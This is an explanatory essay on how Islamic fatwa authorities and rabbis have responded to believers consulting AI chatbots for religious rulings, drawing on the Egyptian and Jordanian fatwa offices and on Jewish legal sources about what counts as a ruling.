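# How religious institutions have responded to believers who consult AI for spiritual and moral guidance

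## Who answers a believer's moral question, and how a chatbot does

Most religions have people whose work includes answering questions about right conduct. A Muslim may ask a mufti whether a mortgage is lawful, a Jew may ask a rabbi about taking medicine on the Sabbath, and a Christian may take a moral question to a priest or pastor. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, believers have also put such questions to chatbots, programs that write replies in ordinary language. Religious bodies have responded with legal opinions, papal and denominational documents, and rules for their own clergy, and some have built their own chatbots.

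In the older arrangement, believers delegate moral authority by letting a qualified person or body settle a moral or religious question for them under known conditions. Traditions differ over who is qualified and how much authority a believer delegates. An observant Muslim or Jew delegates a good deal, while a Protestant, at least in theory, delegates very little.

### How four traditions settle a question

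Islamic law covers worship, food, family life and trade. A believer who is unsure what it requires asks a mufti, a qualified jurist whose answer is called a fatwa. A fatwa usually has no force in state law, and Sunni legal theory generally lets the asker go to a second mufti. Where the older jurists left a question open, a mufti may reach a ruling through ijtihad, a jurist's own reasoning from the sources of the law.

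*Qu'est-ce que La Fatwa?*, by Egypt's state fatwa office, Dar al-Ifta, describes four stages in issuing a fatwa. The mufti must first question the asker about time, place, people and conditions to get a full picture of the problem. The mufti then classifies the problem under a branch of law, derives the ruling from the sources, and applies it to the facts. If the result would defeat the purposes of the law, the mufti must revise it. The asker's circumstances can reverse the answer. In *Sunan Abi Dawud 2387*, a report from one of the main Sunni collections, two men separately ask the Prophet Muhammad whether they may embrace their wives while fasting. He allows it for the first, who is old, and forbids it for the second, who is young.

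A Jew who keeps halakha, Jewish religious law, takes a doubtful case to a rabbi. The rabbi's ruling is a psak, and a rabbi whom others recognise as competent to give psak is a posek. *Wine or Milk?* (Weinbach, 2004) retells a story about Yosef Dov Soloveitchik, the nineteenth-century rabbi of Slutsk. A poor man asked him whether he could use milk for the four cups of wine at the Passover meal. Soloveitchik had his wife give the man far more money than wine costs. Halakha forbids having meat and milk together, so, he explained to her, someone who planned to drink milk at that meal must not have been able to afford meat either. The anecdote is pious, but it illustrates well what people hope for from a rabbi, because Soloveitchik worked out from the question something the man had not told him.

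In Catholicism, by contrast, the magisterium, the teaching authority held by the pope and the bishops, sets out general moral teaching. Believers apply it to particular acts through conscience, their own judgement of what is right to do here and now. A confessor, the priest who hears a Catholic's sins and absolves them, can help with this. So can a spiritual director, an experienced person who regularly guides a believer's life of faith one-to-one and need not be a priest.

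Suppose a woman has to decide whether doctors should take her dying father off a ventilator. The Catholic Church teaches that a family may refuse treatment whose burdens are out of proportion to its likely benefit, but may not aim at the patient's death. She must judge whether the ventilator's burdens are out of proportion for her father, perhaps after talking to a priest. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* defines conscience as a judgement of reason about a concrete act, and teaches that believers must always obey it when it is certain. It adds that conscience can be mistaken, so believers have a lifelong duty to educate it.

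Protestant churches go furthest in leaving the question to the believer. They hold that scripture is the highest authority and that every Christian may read it, though many also have creeds, synods and disciplinary rules. A divorced Baptist who wonders whether she may remarry will read what Jesus and Paul taught about divorce and find that Christians disagree about the exceptions. Her pastor can explain the disagreement, pray with her, tell her what he thinks and even refuse to conduct the wedding, but his opinion binds her only if he persuades her that scripture supports it.

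### Information and ruling

A ruling here means an answer that applies religious law to one person's case and that the person may act on. This differs from telling someone what the law says, and the later arguments about AI depend on that difference.

Early rabbis distinguished between stating the law and giving a ruling to act on. In the Talmud, a collection of rabbinic debates, Rabbi Asi asks Rabbi Yohanan whether his students may act on it when he tells them "this is the halakha" (Jewish law). Rabbi Yohanan replies that they may not, unless he adds that it is halakha for practice (*Bava Batra 130b*, on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts). An older teaching on the same page also bars people from deriving the law just from seeing how a rabbi decided a case. Medieval commentators explained that an onlooker may not know all the facts, or the rabbi may have made a one-time exception.

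A rabbi also remained answerable for his rulings. Rava, another Talmudic rabbi, told two colleagues that if they found a flaw in one of his rulings, they should come to him before tearing it up. He would explain the ruling if he could and withdraw it if he couldn't. If they found the flaw after his death, they should neither tear the ruling up nor learn from it.

The Shulchan Arukh, a sixteenth-century code of Jewish law, defines a ruling (horaah) in its rules on what a student may decide while his teacher is alive. Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of The Rabbinate*, a sheet of study texts, reprints the passage. Someone gives a ruling only when he decides an actual case that has come before him. If people ask a student which authority the law follows, he may tell them what he thinks, because there is no actual case to decide. Repeating law that everybody knows is not a ruling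 either. On one view, the student may even decide from a book that contains the answer, as long as he does not reason from one case to another on his own.

If those rules covered machines, a chatbot that quoted a code would be doing roughly what a student may do, but one that stretched the code to fit a user's unusual circumstances would not. The Talmud describes people who resemble the chatbot that only quotes. These Babylonian Jews memorised the early rabbinic texts and recited them on request, and rabbis relied on them to check a wording. My Jewish Learning's *Sotah 22* recounts that the rabbis were nevertheless rude about them, saying that a reciter does not know what he is saying and that such people "erode the world". The Talmud then narrows the charge to reciters who issue rulings.

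A list of opinions is not a ruling either. J. David Bleich, an Orthodox scholar, explains in *Contemporary Halakhic Problems* that two conflicting views can both be Torah for someone studying them, but a ruling (psak) requires choosing between them.

Muslim jurists also distinguish fatwas from other answers. In Daily News Egypt's *Issuing incorrect fatwas is uncommon, says Grand Mufti Ali Gomaa*, Gomaa, then Egypt's Grand Mufti, says a fatwa puts a human action into one of five legal grades, from obligatory to forbidden. If someone asks whether the Prophet married Maria the Copt and Gomaa says no, that is only "a response to a question". His test depends on the kind of question, whereas the Shulchan Arukh's depends on whether there is a real case to decide. Muftis issue fatwas to whole communities as well as to individuals, so a chatbot that tells the public that some kind of loan is forbidden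 comes closer to imitating a fatwa than a psak.

Catholics and Protestants distinguish between general teaching and the believer's own judgement. A chatbot that tells the woman with the dying father "yes, you may" makes a decision that is at least as much hers as her priest's.

### How a chatbot writes its answer

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose models, built for all users and subjects. Each runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Religious chatbots are set up to answer from a religious tradition or in its voice, and many are general-purpose models with additions.

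A company first trains a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model predicts the next fragment of text, and the training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the correct fragment more probable next time. The text includes scripture, fatwa websites, sermons and forum arguments, and nothing in this procedure reliably ranks a mufti's considered answer above a stranger's post. Religion Watch's *Is AI learning how to transform religion?* (2025) summarises the work of the French political scientist François Mabille, who argues that the training text of a religious AI acts as an implicit canon, shaping its answers by what it includes and leaves out. No religious body chose that canon for general-purpose models.

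The company then trains the model on human ratings. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the company adjusts the first model until it scores well. Companies now also use AI raters and exercises that a computer can mark. This stage makes a chatbot helpful and polite, but it has a drawback for moral questions, because raters are rarely jurists or theologians and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

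The company or an app maker then writes instructions that the model receives before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. The maker of an app for Muslims might instruct the model to follow one school of law and refer divorce questions to a mufti. Some chatbots also use retrieval, in which the program first looks up passages in a chosen library and the model writes its answer from them.

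A reply can therefore be fluent and wrong. Training teaches a model to imitate fatwas and rabbinic opinions well, but it does not store the documents for the model to look up. The likeliest wording is usually correct for a ruling that appears thousands of times in the training text, but for one that appears only twice, it may merely resemble what a jurist would write and may cite a text that does not exist. The prose is equally good in both cases, so readers cannot use it to spot the error. Developers have reduced such errors, partly by training models in abstention, which means choosing not to answer when they lack the knowledge or the standing. Retrieval also helps, since a reader can check the retrieved passage, but the search may return one from the wrong school. Hanafi jurists generally forbid eating crab and Maliki jurists allow it, so a user who asks whether crab is halal without naming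 a school could get either answer.

Even with better recall, a chatbot would still have little information beyond what the user types. Some products keep notes from earlier conversations, and a chatbot can prompt the user for more detail, but it cannot check what the user types or consult the neighbours.

A chatbot can miss what a scholar notices about the person asking. *Ibn Abbas on Fatwa* (Abu Amina Elias, 2015) translates a report in which a man asked Ibn Abbas, a companion of the Prophet, whether someone who kills a believer can repent. Ibn Abbas told him no, there was only hellfire. His companions were puzzled, because he had earlier taught the opposite. He said he suspected that the man was angry and meant to kill someone, and when they followed the man, they found this was true. Typed into a chatbot, the same question would look like one about doctrine. Another report has Ibn Abbas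 denying repentance outright, so the story of the angry man is safer as a model of good practice than as biography.

Comparing chatbots only with Ibn Abbas would be unfair, though. Dar al-Ifta's *E-Fatwa in the AI Age* describes the traditional fatwa as a direct and often personal exchange, usually within a shared local context. That fits a neighbourhood mufti, but for centuries muftis also answered short written queries that left out names and places, and people worded these carefully to get the answer they wanted. A mufti who replied on the same slip of paper knew little more about the asker than a chatbot does, although he knew the local customs and was, in theory, supposed to point out when a query was too vague to answer.

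### The precedent of printing

Before chatbots, printing gave believers a way to bypass scholars. Until then, ideas had moved slowly, and many medieval scholars were unknown outside their own regions. Fram's *The Codification of Jewish Law on the Cusp of Modernity* describes an "information explosion" in the late fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, as printers sent hundreds of copies of legal works across Europe and the Mediterranean. Joseph Caro's Shulchan Arukh, printed in Venice in 1565–66, quickly became the standard code although no government or communal body adopted it.

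Benjamin Slonik, a Polish rabbi, ruled that printed holy books had the same sanctity as handwritten ones, according to Wolkenfeld (2026) in *Tech Revolutions and Rabbinic Responses*. Some rabbis worried less about the printing press itself than about who would use the books. They feared, according to COJS's *Impact of Printing*, that people without a rabbi's instruction would misunderstand the law. Wolkenfeld also quotes the historian Elchanan Reiner on the deeper objection that a printed manual "freezes" a law that must stay fluid, in a system where "authority is personal".

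Hayim ben Bezalel, a sixteenth-century rabbi in Germany, complained in the preface to *Vikuaḥ mayim ḥayim* (Posen Library) that the new codes made people lazy about the older works and that the public relied on the codes exclusively. He had once compiled a digest of the food laws as a private memory aid, and when young men in his house secretly copied it, he took the copy from them in a rage. He allowed that a printed manual might do less harm in Poland, where no one could teach the law without permission from the community's rabbi. Most German Jews lived far from such communities and had only the book. He also complained that the publisher of a rival manual had put Germany on its first page to attract buyers, although the author had not written about German customs. His remedy was that only people fit to teach the law should rule from it.

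Some authorities went further and restricted what people could print or read. According to an essay in Sapir, a journal of Jewish ideas, the rabbis of Salonika in 1529 forbade Jews to print anything without the permission of six rabbis, on pain of a ban. Church authorities burned the Talmud in several Italian towns and made Hebrew printers submit to a censor. The Catholic Index of forbidden books of 1564 let lay people read the Bible in their own language only with written permission from a bishop or inquisitor, given on the advice of the reader's priest. In England, a 1543 act of Parliament barred most women, apprentices and labourers from reading the English Bible. When the Ottoman sultan licensed a Turkish-language press in 1727, with a fatwa in support, he excluded books on religion and Islamic law.

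These controls slowed some kinds of book in some places, but printing spread anyway. The more lasting response came from Moses Isserles of Krakow, whose manual had so annoyed Hayim ben Bezalel. According to Fram, when Caro's legal works reached Isserles, he dropped the compendium he was writing and wrote glosses on Caro instead. His glosses added the customs of northern European Jews to the text that people were already using.

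The Sapir essay draws an optimistic lesson from this history and predicts that AI, like printing, will do more good than harm. It also acknowledges that analogies cannot always capture a new technology, and this one misses a large difference. Every reader of the Shulchan Arukh got the same words, and the reader or a rabbi still had to decide whether they fitted the case. A chatbot replies to the user's own account of the case. Mabille makes a related point when he argues that earlier media transmitted the sacred message, while AI helps to produce it. Hayim ben Bezalel feared that people would use a book as if it were a rabbi, and a chatbot makes that mistake much easier because its reply discusses the user's own marriage or dying father.

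## Islamic fatwa authorities: AI may inform a believer but cannot issue a fatwa

Someone who often used AI applications for questions about Islamic law asked Dar al-Ifta whether this was permissible. Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, replied that Muslims may not rely on such applications to obtain a fatwa. The Arabic text of his reply is dated 22 September 2025, and Dar al-Ifta's English version, *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, gives his full reasoning.

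Officials in several other Muslim countries also say that a believer may use AI to learn about Islamic law, but that only a qualified person can issue a fatwa. Their reasons differ, and some depend on chatbots making mistakes.

### The reasoning of the Egyptian fatwa

Ayyad first argues that using AI in general is permissible in principle. The Quran teaches that God has put everything in the heavens and on earth at people's service, and according to a hadith, a report of the Prophet's words, whatever God left unmentioned is pardoned.

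Ayyad then narrows this with two legal maxims, citing the thirteenth-century jurist al-Izz ibn Abd al-Salam. The first is that a means takes the same ruling as its goal. Using AI to forge a contract is forbidden because forgery is, and using it for a duty can itself be a duty. The second is that a ruling applies when its effective cause is present and lapses when that cause is absent. The standard example is wine, which is forbidden because it intoxicates, so the prohibition lapses once the wine turns to vinegar. Ayyad uses the maxims to argue that AI has no single ruling, because the ruling depends on what people use it for.

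Using AI to obtain a fatwa is a serious matter. Ayyad points out that a Quranic verse about inheritance describes God himself as giving a ruling. He also quotes al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century Syrian jurist, who called the mufti an heir of the prophets and repeated a saying that a mufti signs on God's behalf.

Ayyad takes the personal conditions for a mufti from Ibn al-Salah, another thirteenth-century scholar. A mufti must be a Muslim who is accountable under the law, which in practice means a sane adult. He must be honest, trustworthy, upright, insightful, sound of mind, well behaved in private and in public, able to derive rulings, and vigilant, since some askers slant their questions. Ibn al-Salah added that nobody should rely on a person who lacks these qualities, even one learned enough for ijtihad.

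Ayyad writes that experience has shown the applications may give answers that are right, wrong or contrary to settled law. He says they follow no sound method for deriving rulings and cannot assess the information they receive or the conclusions they reach. He gives no examples and cites no tests.

He also argues from custom. Some rulings rest on what people in a place usually do, and these rulings change with time, place, circumstances and person. He quotes al-Qarafi, a thirteenth-century jurist in Cairo, who wrote that applying such a ruling after the custom has changed shows ignorance of the religion. In one of al-Qarafi's examples, a couple who already live together dispute whether the husband has paid the dower, the sum he owes his bride. Early jurists in Medina believed the husband, because brides there did not move in until they had the money. Where husbands commonly pay later, the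 same reasoning favours the wife. A chatbot that had learned the Medinan answer from old books could wrongly repeat it to a couple in Cairo.

Ayyad rules that relying on AI for a fatwa is impermissible because "no current applications" match the flexibility of people trained to issue one. The Arabic wording is that no such programs exist "until now". He concedes that some applications perform at expert level, but only in tasks other than issuing fatwas.

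Ayyad's ruling therefore rests on what the software cannot yet do. He spends a good part of the text on faith and character, but he never concludes that a machine has neither and so could not be a mufti however well it performed. He rules only against relying on AI to obtain a fatwa, so a Muslim is still free to ask a chatbot what the schools of law hold about dower.

### Interpreting the Quran

A few months later, Dar al-Ifta ruled on a related question, whether Muslims may use AI tools such as ChatGPT to interpret Quranic verses. Aaj News' *Egypt's Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026), published on 28 January, reported the office's answer that relying on them "independently or entirely" is forbidden. The office argued that AI works by statistical processing and does not truly comprehend the Quran, that its sources are uncertain, and that its errors would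 attach false meanings to God's words. Middle East AI News' *Egypt's Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation* adds that the office also objected to the models mixing material from different languages and methods, some of it from unqualified people.

In Ata's *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?*, a report for Gulf News, Ayyad says that interpretation belongs to people with the recognised tools for it, and tells readers to consult established commentaries or ask trusted scholars. The word "ban" is a little strong, because a reader who asks a chatbot which verses mention orphans and then looks them up in a commentary is not relying entirely on the chatbot.

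The Quran ruling depends on method, sources and comprehension, and a developer could improve the first two. The argument from custom plays almost no part, because a verse means the same thing whoever asks about it, whereas the answer to the dower dispute varies by city.

Egyptian officials have continued to repeat this position. Al-Shorouk (2026), a Cairo newspaper, reported in July that Dar al-Ifta's secretary-general for fatwa had again ruled out relying on AI independently to interpret the Quran. On 1 December the paper published a statement by the head of the Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs, a state body, that AI tools are neither an approved religious reference nor a standard for legal rulings. In November Gamal al-Din (2026), a journalist at the Egyptian newspaper Youm7, tested AI with 15 queries on interpretation and found contradictory answers and altered texts. The test was small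 and informal, but it supports Dar al-Ifta's complaint better than the rulings, which contain no examples.

### When a spouse asks about divorce

Ayyad gives believers more practical advice in an article, *Resolving Family Issues*. He imagines a teenager, tired of warnings about AI, who asks whether the Prophet would use it if he were alive today. Ayyad answers that the Prophet taught Muslims to use available tools for good ends. He says asking a chatbot a religious question is "not necessarily wrong", provided the teenager understands the limits of the answer. A chatbot can help people find sources, learn basic concepts, compare scholars' opinions and work out what to ask a scholar. Serious questions about faith, family or private life should then go to a trustworthy, qualified person.

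Ayyad worries most about family questions. A chatbot's polished reply may overlook a difference between schools of law, or combine opinions from different contexts into a conclusion that no qualified scholar would accept. He gives the example of someone who reads that a divorce has taken effect and may act on it at once. He does not explain the example in detail, but Islamic divorce law shows why he chose it.

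A woman might tell a chatbot that her husband shouted "you are divorced" during a quarrel last night, and ask whether they are still married. Under classical Islamic law, a husband can end a marriage by saying so, without a court. The chatbot could answer her confidently from that one sentence, but a mufti would need to know much more.

A mufti would start with the husband's exact words. "You are divorced" is an explicit formula, and Sunni jurists generally hold that it takes effect even if the husband did not mean it. "Go back to your mother" can also be a divorce, but usually only if he intended one. "I'm going to divorce you" is a threat and changes nothing. A wife typing the question may be translating from Arabic or Urdu, and a small mistake could change which category the sentence falls into.

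She may have left out a condition. If the husband actually said "if you visit your sister, you are divorced", and she went, most classical jurists held that the divorce took effect. Ibn Taymiyya, a Damascus jurist who died in 1328, disagreed in cases where the husband only wanted to stop the visit. Egypt's family law of 1929 adopts a similar rule.

Whether a divorce is valid also depends on the husband's state of mind. Ordinary anger does not invalidate it, since few husbands pronounce divorce calmly, but jurists disregard the words of a man too enraged to know what he was saying. The 1929 law also disregards a divorce pronounced by a husband who was drunk or coerced. Classical Hanafi jurists, whose school otherwise shaped much of Egyptian family law, generally upheld such divorces.

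The mufti would then ask how often this has happened. After a first or second divorce, the husband may take his wife back during a waiting period, which for most women lasts about three menstrual cycles. After a third he may not, and the couple cannot remarry unless she first marries another man and that marriage ends. So the mufti has to decide whether words spoken in earlier quarrels counted as divorces. If the husband said "three times" last night, the four Sunni schools traditionally count three divorces, while the Egyptian law counts one.

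Whether a divorce is valid can depend entirely on the couple's school of Islamic law. Twelver Shia, the majority in Iran, require two upright witnesses, so for them a divorce that a man shouts at his wife when they are alone has no effect.

A mufti would probably also want to speak to the husband, who alone knows what he meant and may remember the words differently. The mufti might decide that the couple need a mediator before a ruling. Ayyad cites the Quran's instruction that, when a couple are close to a breach, each family should appoint an arbiter.

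Either wrong answer can do harm. If the chatbot wrongly tells the woman that she is divorced, she may leave home and, after the waiting period, marry someone else while she is still her first husband's wife. If it wrongly tells her that she is not, the harm may stay hidden for years. Hanafi jurists treat a return to married life after a first divorce as taking the wife back, so nothing seems wrong. But the couple will have miscounted their divorces, and a later one may end the marriage for good when they think they have another chance. If last night's divorce was the third, they will be living together unlawfully, and she may one day claim a widow's share of his estate that she has no right to.

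None of this proves that a chatbot must fail. The questions above are fairly few, and a developer could instruct a chatbot to ask them all before answering. It might do so more reliably than a tired mufti. The mufti also doesn't always meet the couple in person. According to Middle East AI News, Dar al-Ifta issued 3,470 fatwas in 2024 through FatwaPro, a phone app aimed largely at Muslims in Western countries. A mufti answering through the app, like those who once answered written slips, knows little beyond what the asker has written, though he can refuse to answer until the husband gets in touch.

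### Rules for muftis who use AI

In April 2026, Jordan's state fatwa office, the Iftaa Department, published an article on AI from the mufti's perspective. *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, by the department's researcher AbdulRahman al-Sharif (2026), lists seven conditions for a mufti. Several match Ibn al-Salah's, including being a Muslim, piety and soundness of mind. Al-Sharif also asks for an understanding of present-day life and custom, and skill in weighing one legal opinion against another. The last condition is the ability to bear responsibility for a ruling and its consequences.

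He concludes from these conditions that no machine or software can issue a fatwa, and that nobody may attribute a fatwa to AI. His conclusion goes further than Ayyad's verdict because it does not depend on how good current applications are. It carries less authority, though, because it appears in a researcher's article, not a formal ruling of the department.

Al-Sharif welcomes AI as an assistant. He says a mufti may use it to gather the opinions of earlier jurists, index evidence, archive old fatwas and study trends in them, and identify exactly what jurists disagree about in a recurring case. Al-Sharif then sets out guidelines, citing the *Charter of Fatwa in Light of Digital Transformation* from the General Secretariat for Fatwa Authorities Worldwide, an international body that Egypt's Grand Mufti heads.

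The guidelines require the mufti to review everything the AI produces and to follow his institution's approved legal method. He must never use AI to generate his ijtihad, only to support it. He must tell the asker that the fatwa is the product of human reasoning and that AI was only a tool. When a case is new to the law, he should use AI only to understand the facts. For example, a mufti asked about a new kind of digital investment could ask a chatbot how investors make money from it, but not whether the profit counts as forbidden interest.

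The restriction on new cases makes sense, because those are the cases where a model has the fewest earlier rulings to draw on and the mufti has the least to check its answer against. Dar al-Ifta filed Ayyad's fatwa on AI under new cases, so al-Sharif's advice would also cover the question of whether chatbots may issue fatwas.

Other parts are harder to apply. Al-Sharif treats identifying the point of disagreement as assistance that does not affect the essence of the fatwa. Yet a mufti who accepts a chatbot's statement of what is in dispute has already accepted part of the answer. In the divorce case, a summary that framed the dispute as one about anger and omitted the witnesses Shia law requires would mislead him before he began to reason. Al-Sharif also does not say how much review is enough. He forbids a mufti to pass on a ruling without understanding its context and effects, which rules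 out signing drafts unread, but a mufti could read each draft and still miss what the model had left out.

A mufti who answers online has duties towards the asker as well as towards the sources. Yusuf bin Saeed, in a paper on a Saudi government website, tells digital muftis to consider whether a fatwa would do more harm than good, and to treat the asker kindly. A mufti who forbids something should also point to a lawful substitute. If he tells a young couple that they may not take an ordinary mortgage, for example, he should explain what kinds of finance they may use. Bin Saeed is writing about human muftis, but a developer could build much of this into a chatbot, including the choice not to answer.

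### Other official statements

No central authority can settle the question for all Muslims. The closest thing to an international body of jurists is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, which belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a league of Muslim-majority states. The academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adopted in Doha that May, declares AI permissible on six conditions, including that its purpose be lawful, that it bring benefit and prevent harm, that it not insult religions, and that people use it honestly and openly. The resolution does not mention fatwas, but according to Dar al-Ifta's *From Doha*, Ayyad insisted at the same meeting that only qualified scholars should issue them and called for a code of ethics.

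The General Secretariat discussed the subject in August 2025, at a conference in Cairo with delegations from more than eighty countries. Dar al-Ifta's report of the closing statement (2025) lists sixteen recommendations. One is to teach the public about the danger of seeking answers from AI applications "not subject to review and evaluation". Others are to add AI skills to the training of muftis and to develop AI tools for what the statement calls moderate fatwa.

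The wording about review leaves room for applications that scholars have checked. In December 2025, three months after Ayyad's fatwa, Dar al-Ifta's statement on a second symposium (2025) announced its own model, "AI Fatwa", which is meant to analyse questions and provide "precise Sharia rulings". The announcement is hard to reconcile with a view that no machine may issue a ruling, and fits better with a view that the public should not use unsupervised machines. It also gives sceptics a reason to suspect that Dar al-Ifta is partly defending its own position, although a wish to control quality would explain the same conduct.

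In the Emirates, the state's Council for Fatwa has launched a charter to regulate fatwas. Its chairman, Abdullah bin Bayyah, told Khaleej Times that the charter responded to new developments, including AI, for which jurists have no precedent. Emirati and Egyptian officials also discussed cooperation on AI in fatwa work during the Cairo conference, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE and Egypt discuss AI integration in fatwa issuance* (2025). An earlier Emirati experiment with automated fatwas lasted less than two years. *Chat GPMufti*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes its end to a government shift towards business uses of AI, not to a religious objection. According to the same article, religious leaders in Iran call AI one more tool in the clergy's hands.

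Indonesian officials take a position similar to Ayyad's. Layli (2026), in *Ustadz AI tidak Bisa Menjadi Rujukan Agama* ("AI preachers cannot be a religious reference"), a reader's post on the site of the newspaper Republika, relays comments by Muchlis Hanafi of the religious affairs ministry. Hanafi accepts that young people will look for quick answers online and wants them to learn to sort good information from bad, but he says questions that need a legal determination must still go to scholars. Berita Harian's *ChatHPT Muhammadiyah* (2026) reported in November that Muhammadiyah, one of the country's largest Muslim organisations, had launched its own AI service for religious guidance.

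In Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, Nurul Iman Mohd Zain, a lecturer in Islamic law, takes a position close to al-Sharif's. She permits AI as a supervised aid to scholars but considers current systems incapable of ethical judgement or of understanding the law's purposes. This is an academic opinion, not a ruling by one of Malaysia's state muftis.

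The clearest version of the shared rule for an ordinary believer comes from an unofficial website, Questions on Islam. Its article *Is it permissible to ask religious questions to artificial intelligence?* says that believers may ask AI to learn but may not act on its answer as if it were a fatwa.

### Would an accurate model change the answer?

Ayyad's September fatwa forbids relying on AI because no program yet matches a trained mufti. He also quotes the maxim that a ruling lapses when its cause does. The ban on wine, for example, no longer applies once the wine has become vinegar. By the same reasoning, his prohibition would lose most of its force if a future model answered questions of Islamic law as accurately as the best muftis and asked for all the facts it needed.

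The argument from custom would hold up a little longer. A model might state the law perfectly and still omit that husbands in one town customarily pay the dower late. But it could prompt the user for that information, or its makers could supply it, and a mufti in Cairo who answers a stranger in Chicago through an app also has to learn the local customs.

Comparisons with other professions do not help much either. Mustafa Abdel Karim, an adviser to Ayyad, argued on television that people would not go to a non-doctor for the "medicine of bodies" and should not go to a non-specialist for the "medicine of religions", according to Vetogate (2026), an Egyptian news site. Patients care about a doctor's qualifications mainly because they predict good treatment. If a machine treated patients as well as a doctor does, the analogy would favour the machine.

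According to the Quran ruling, AI does not truly comprehend the text. That might be true even of a model that never made a mistake, but it is less clear why it would matter to the person asking. Later jurists let people who had only memorised their school's rulings pass them on, though many regarded this as transmission and not as a true fatwa.

Al-Sharif's argument that a mufti must be able to bear responsibility still holds, and it matters to the asker as well as to the mufti. In Islamic legal theory, most Muslims lack the learning to derive rulings themselves, so they must ask someone qualified. If the woman follows a qualified mufti and he turns out to be wrong, she has still done what the law requires of her. A hadith in Abu Dawud's collection puts the sin of a fatwa given without knowledge on the person who gave it. A chatbot cannot take on a sin, so a believer who acts on its answer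 has not handed responsibility to anyone. The Fiqh Academy has recommended a study of whether AI should have legal personality, but that status could at most let an injured user sue the AI and would not make it answerable to God.

The requirement that a mufti be honest and pious may not rule out AI. Saad al-Shithri, a Saudi scholar, defines a mufti as someone who reports God's ruling without the power to enforce it. Reporters need to be honest because listeners usually cannot check what they say. If honesty and piety are required only to make the report reliable, a machine of proven reliability would serve just as well. Muslims already trust phone apps for prayer times without requiring the apps to be pious.

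The tradition gives some evidence that reliability is not the whole purpose. Twelver Shia follow a senior jurist, and most of their authorities hold that a believer choosing one for the first time must choose a living one. A jurist's rulings do not become less accurate when he dies, so the rule must protect something else, perhaps a relationship with a person who can still answer for his rulings and revise them. Sunni practice is weaker evidence, because Sunnis follow schools whose founders died more than a thousand years ago, although living muftis apply the school to each case.

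The argument from responsibility is also narrower than al-Sharif's wording implies. It shows that the output of an accurate model is not a fatwa, but not that a believer may never act on what a chatbot tells her. On the same page as his article is a short fatwa by the Jordanian department that perfume does not break a fast, though a fasting person does better to avoid it. If a chatbot repeated that answer faithfully and named the department, a woman who put on perfume in Ramadan would be relying on the department's muftis, who are responsible for the ruling. If the chatbot instead composed a new answer from her account of a quarrel, no mufti would be responsible for it.

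A strict rule is hardest on Muslims who have no mufti nearby. *Fatwā and AI* (Ahmed, 2024), a review of the academic literature, lists access in remote areas among AI's main benefits and recommends a partnership in which a human mufti still judges the context. Al-Sharif's rules would allow a version of this. A model could question the woman, draft an answer and send her replies and the draft to a mufti, who could call her husband before signing. If the drafts became very accurate, the mufti would seldom need to change one, and he would have to make sure he was still deciding each case, not just signing the drafts.

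## Rabbis on whether a machine could rule in Jewish law

Ayyad and al-Sharif asked what qualifications a mufti needs and whether software meets them, but rabbis have argued more about what a ruling is. In *AI and Jewish Law* (2025), Michael Broyde concludes that whether AI can ever issue a psak, or ruling, depends on how one defines the term. Broyde is a law professor at Emory University and a former director of the Beth Din of America, a rabbinical court.

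If a psak, or ruling, is the correct application of the law to a case, a machine that reliably applies the law correctly can give one. But if a psak is something a qualified person does for the asker, a machine's answer is not a psak even when it is right, just as a reporter's correct prediction of a verdict is not a verdict.

### Why a correct answer might not be a ruling

Netanel Wiederblank, who teaches at Yeshiva University's rabbinical seminary in New York, thinks that only a person can give a psak (a ruling in Jewish law). His essay "Ten Reasons Why We Cannot Turn to AI for Psak" appeared in *Illuminating the Future*, the 2024 Hanukkah issue on AI of the seminary magazine Torah To-Go.

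Wiederblank begins by imagining a much better machine than the ones he knew. Developers train it on all of rabbinic literature, and it outscores every student at the seminary on the same original questions when examiners mark the answers blind. He grants that relying on it would seem reasonable, but offers ten reasons not to. Six of them would hold even if the machine never made a mistake.

He argues first that a psak does not exist until a qualified person issues it. In a Talmudic story, Rabbi Eliezer and his colleagues disagree about whether an oven can become ritually impure. When his arguments fail to persuade them, he calls for miracles. A carob tree flies out of the ground, a stream runs backwards, and finally a voice from heaven declares that the law follows Rabbi Eliezer. Rabbi Yehoshua answers by quoting Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stands. Nissim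 of Girona, a fourteenth-century commentator known as the Ran, held that Rabbi Eliezer was right but that the majority's ruling was still the law, because God had given the decision to human judges.

A voice from heaven is more reliable than any software, so the story shows that accuracy alone is not enough to make a ruling valid. The story is weaker evidence against AI, though, because the voice sided with Rabbi Eliezer without giving reasons. A chatbot can produce arguments, and the majority could weigh those as they weighed Rabbi Eliezer's.

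Wiederblank also argues that God told Jews whom to ask. Deuteronomy 17 sends hard cases to the priests and to the judge "in those days". *Sefer ha-Chinuch*, a medieval work on the commandments, extends this from the high court in Jerusalem to the great sage of each generation. A Jew who follows a qualified rabbi has therefore obeyed God even if the rabbi errs. Muslims who follow a qualified mufti are in a similar position. In the Talmud, the people of Rabbi Eliezer's town follow his teaching and cut wood on the Sabbath to prepare for circumcisions. Most rabbis consider this a grave violation, but God rewards the town. Wiederblank writes that someone who asks a computer is trying to "outsmart the Torah".

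According to some medieval authorities, a psak can also change the status of the thing it concerns. If a rabbi rules that a piece of meat is not kosher, the meat becomes forbidden, and a second rabbi cannot permit it unless the first made a plain mistake. A drunk rabbi's answer does not count as a psak, even if it is correct. Wiederblank acknowledges that the theory that a psak changes an object's status is only one view and covers only that particular piece of meat. In an endnote, he includes the doubts of the Ran, who preferred to explain the ban on second opinions as a way to protect the first rabbi's honour and keep the Torah from looking like two Torahs. The Ran would not overrule his predecessors in practice, but if his explanation is right, the ban has little bearing on whether a machine could issue a psak.

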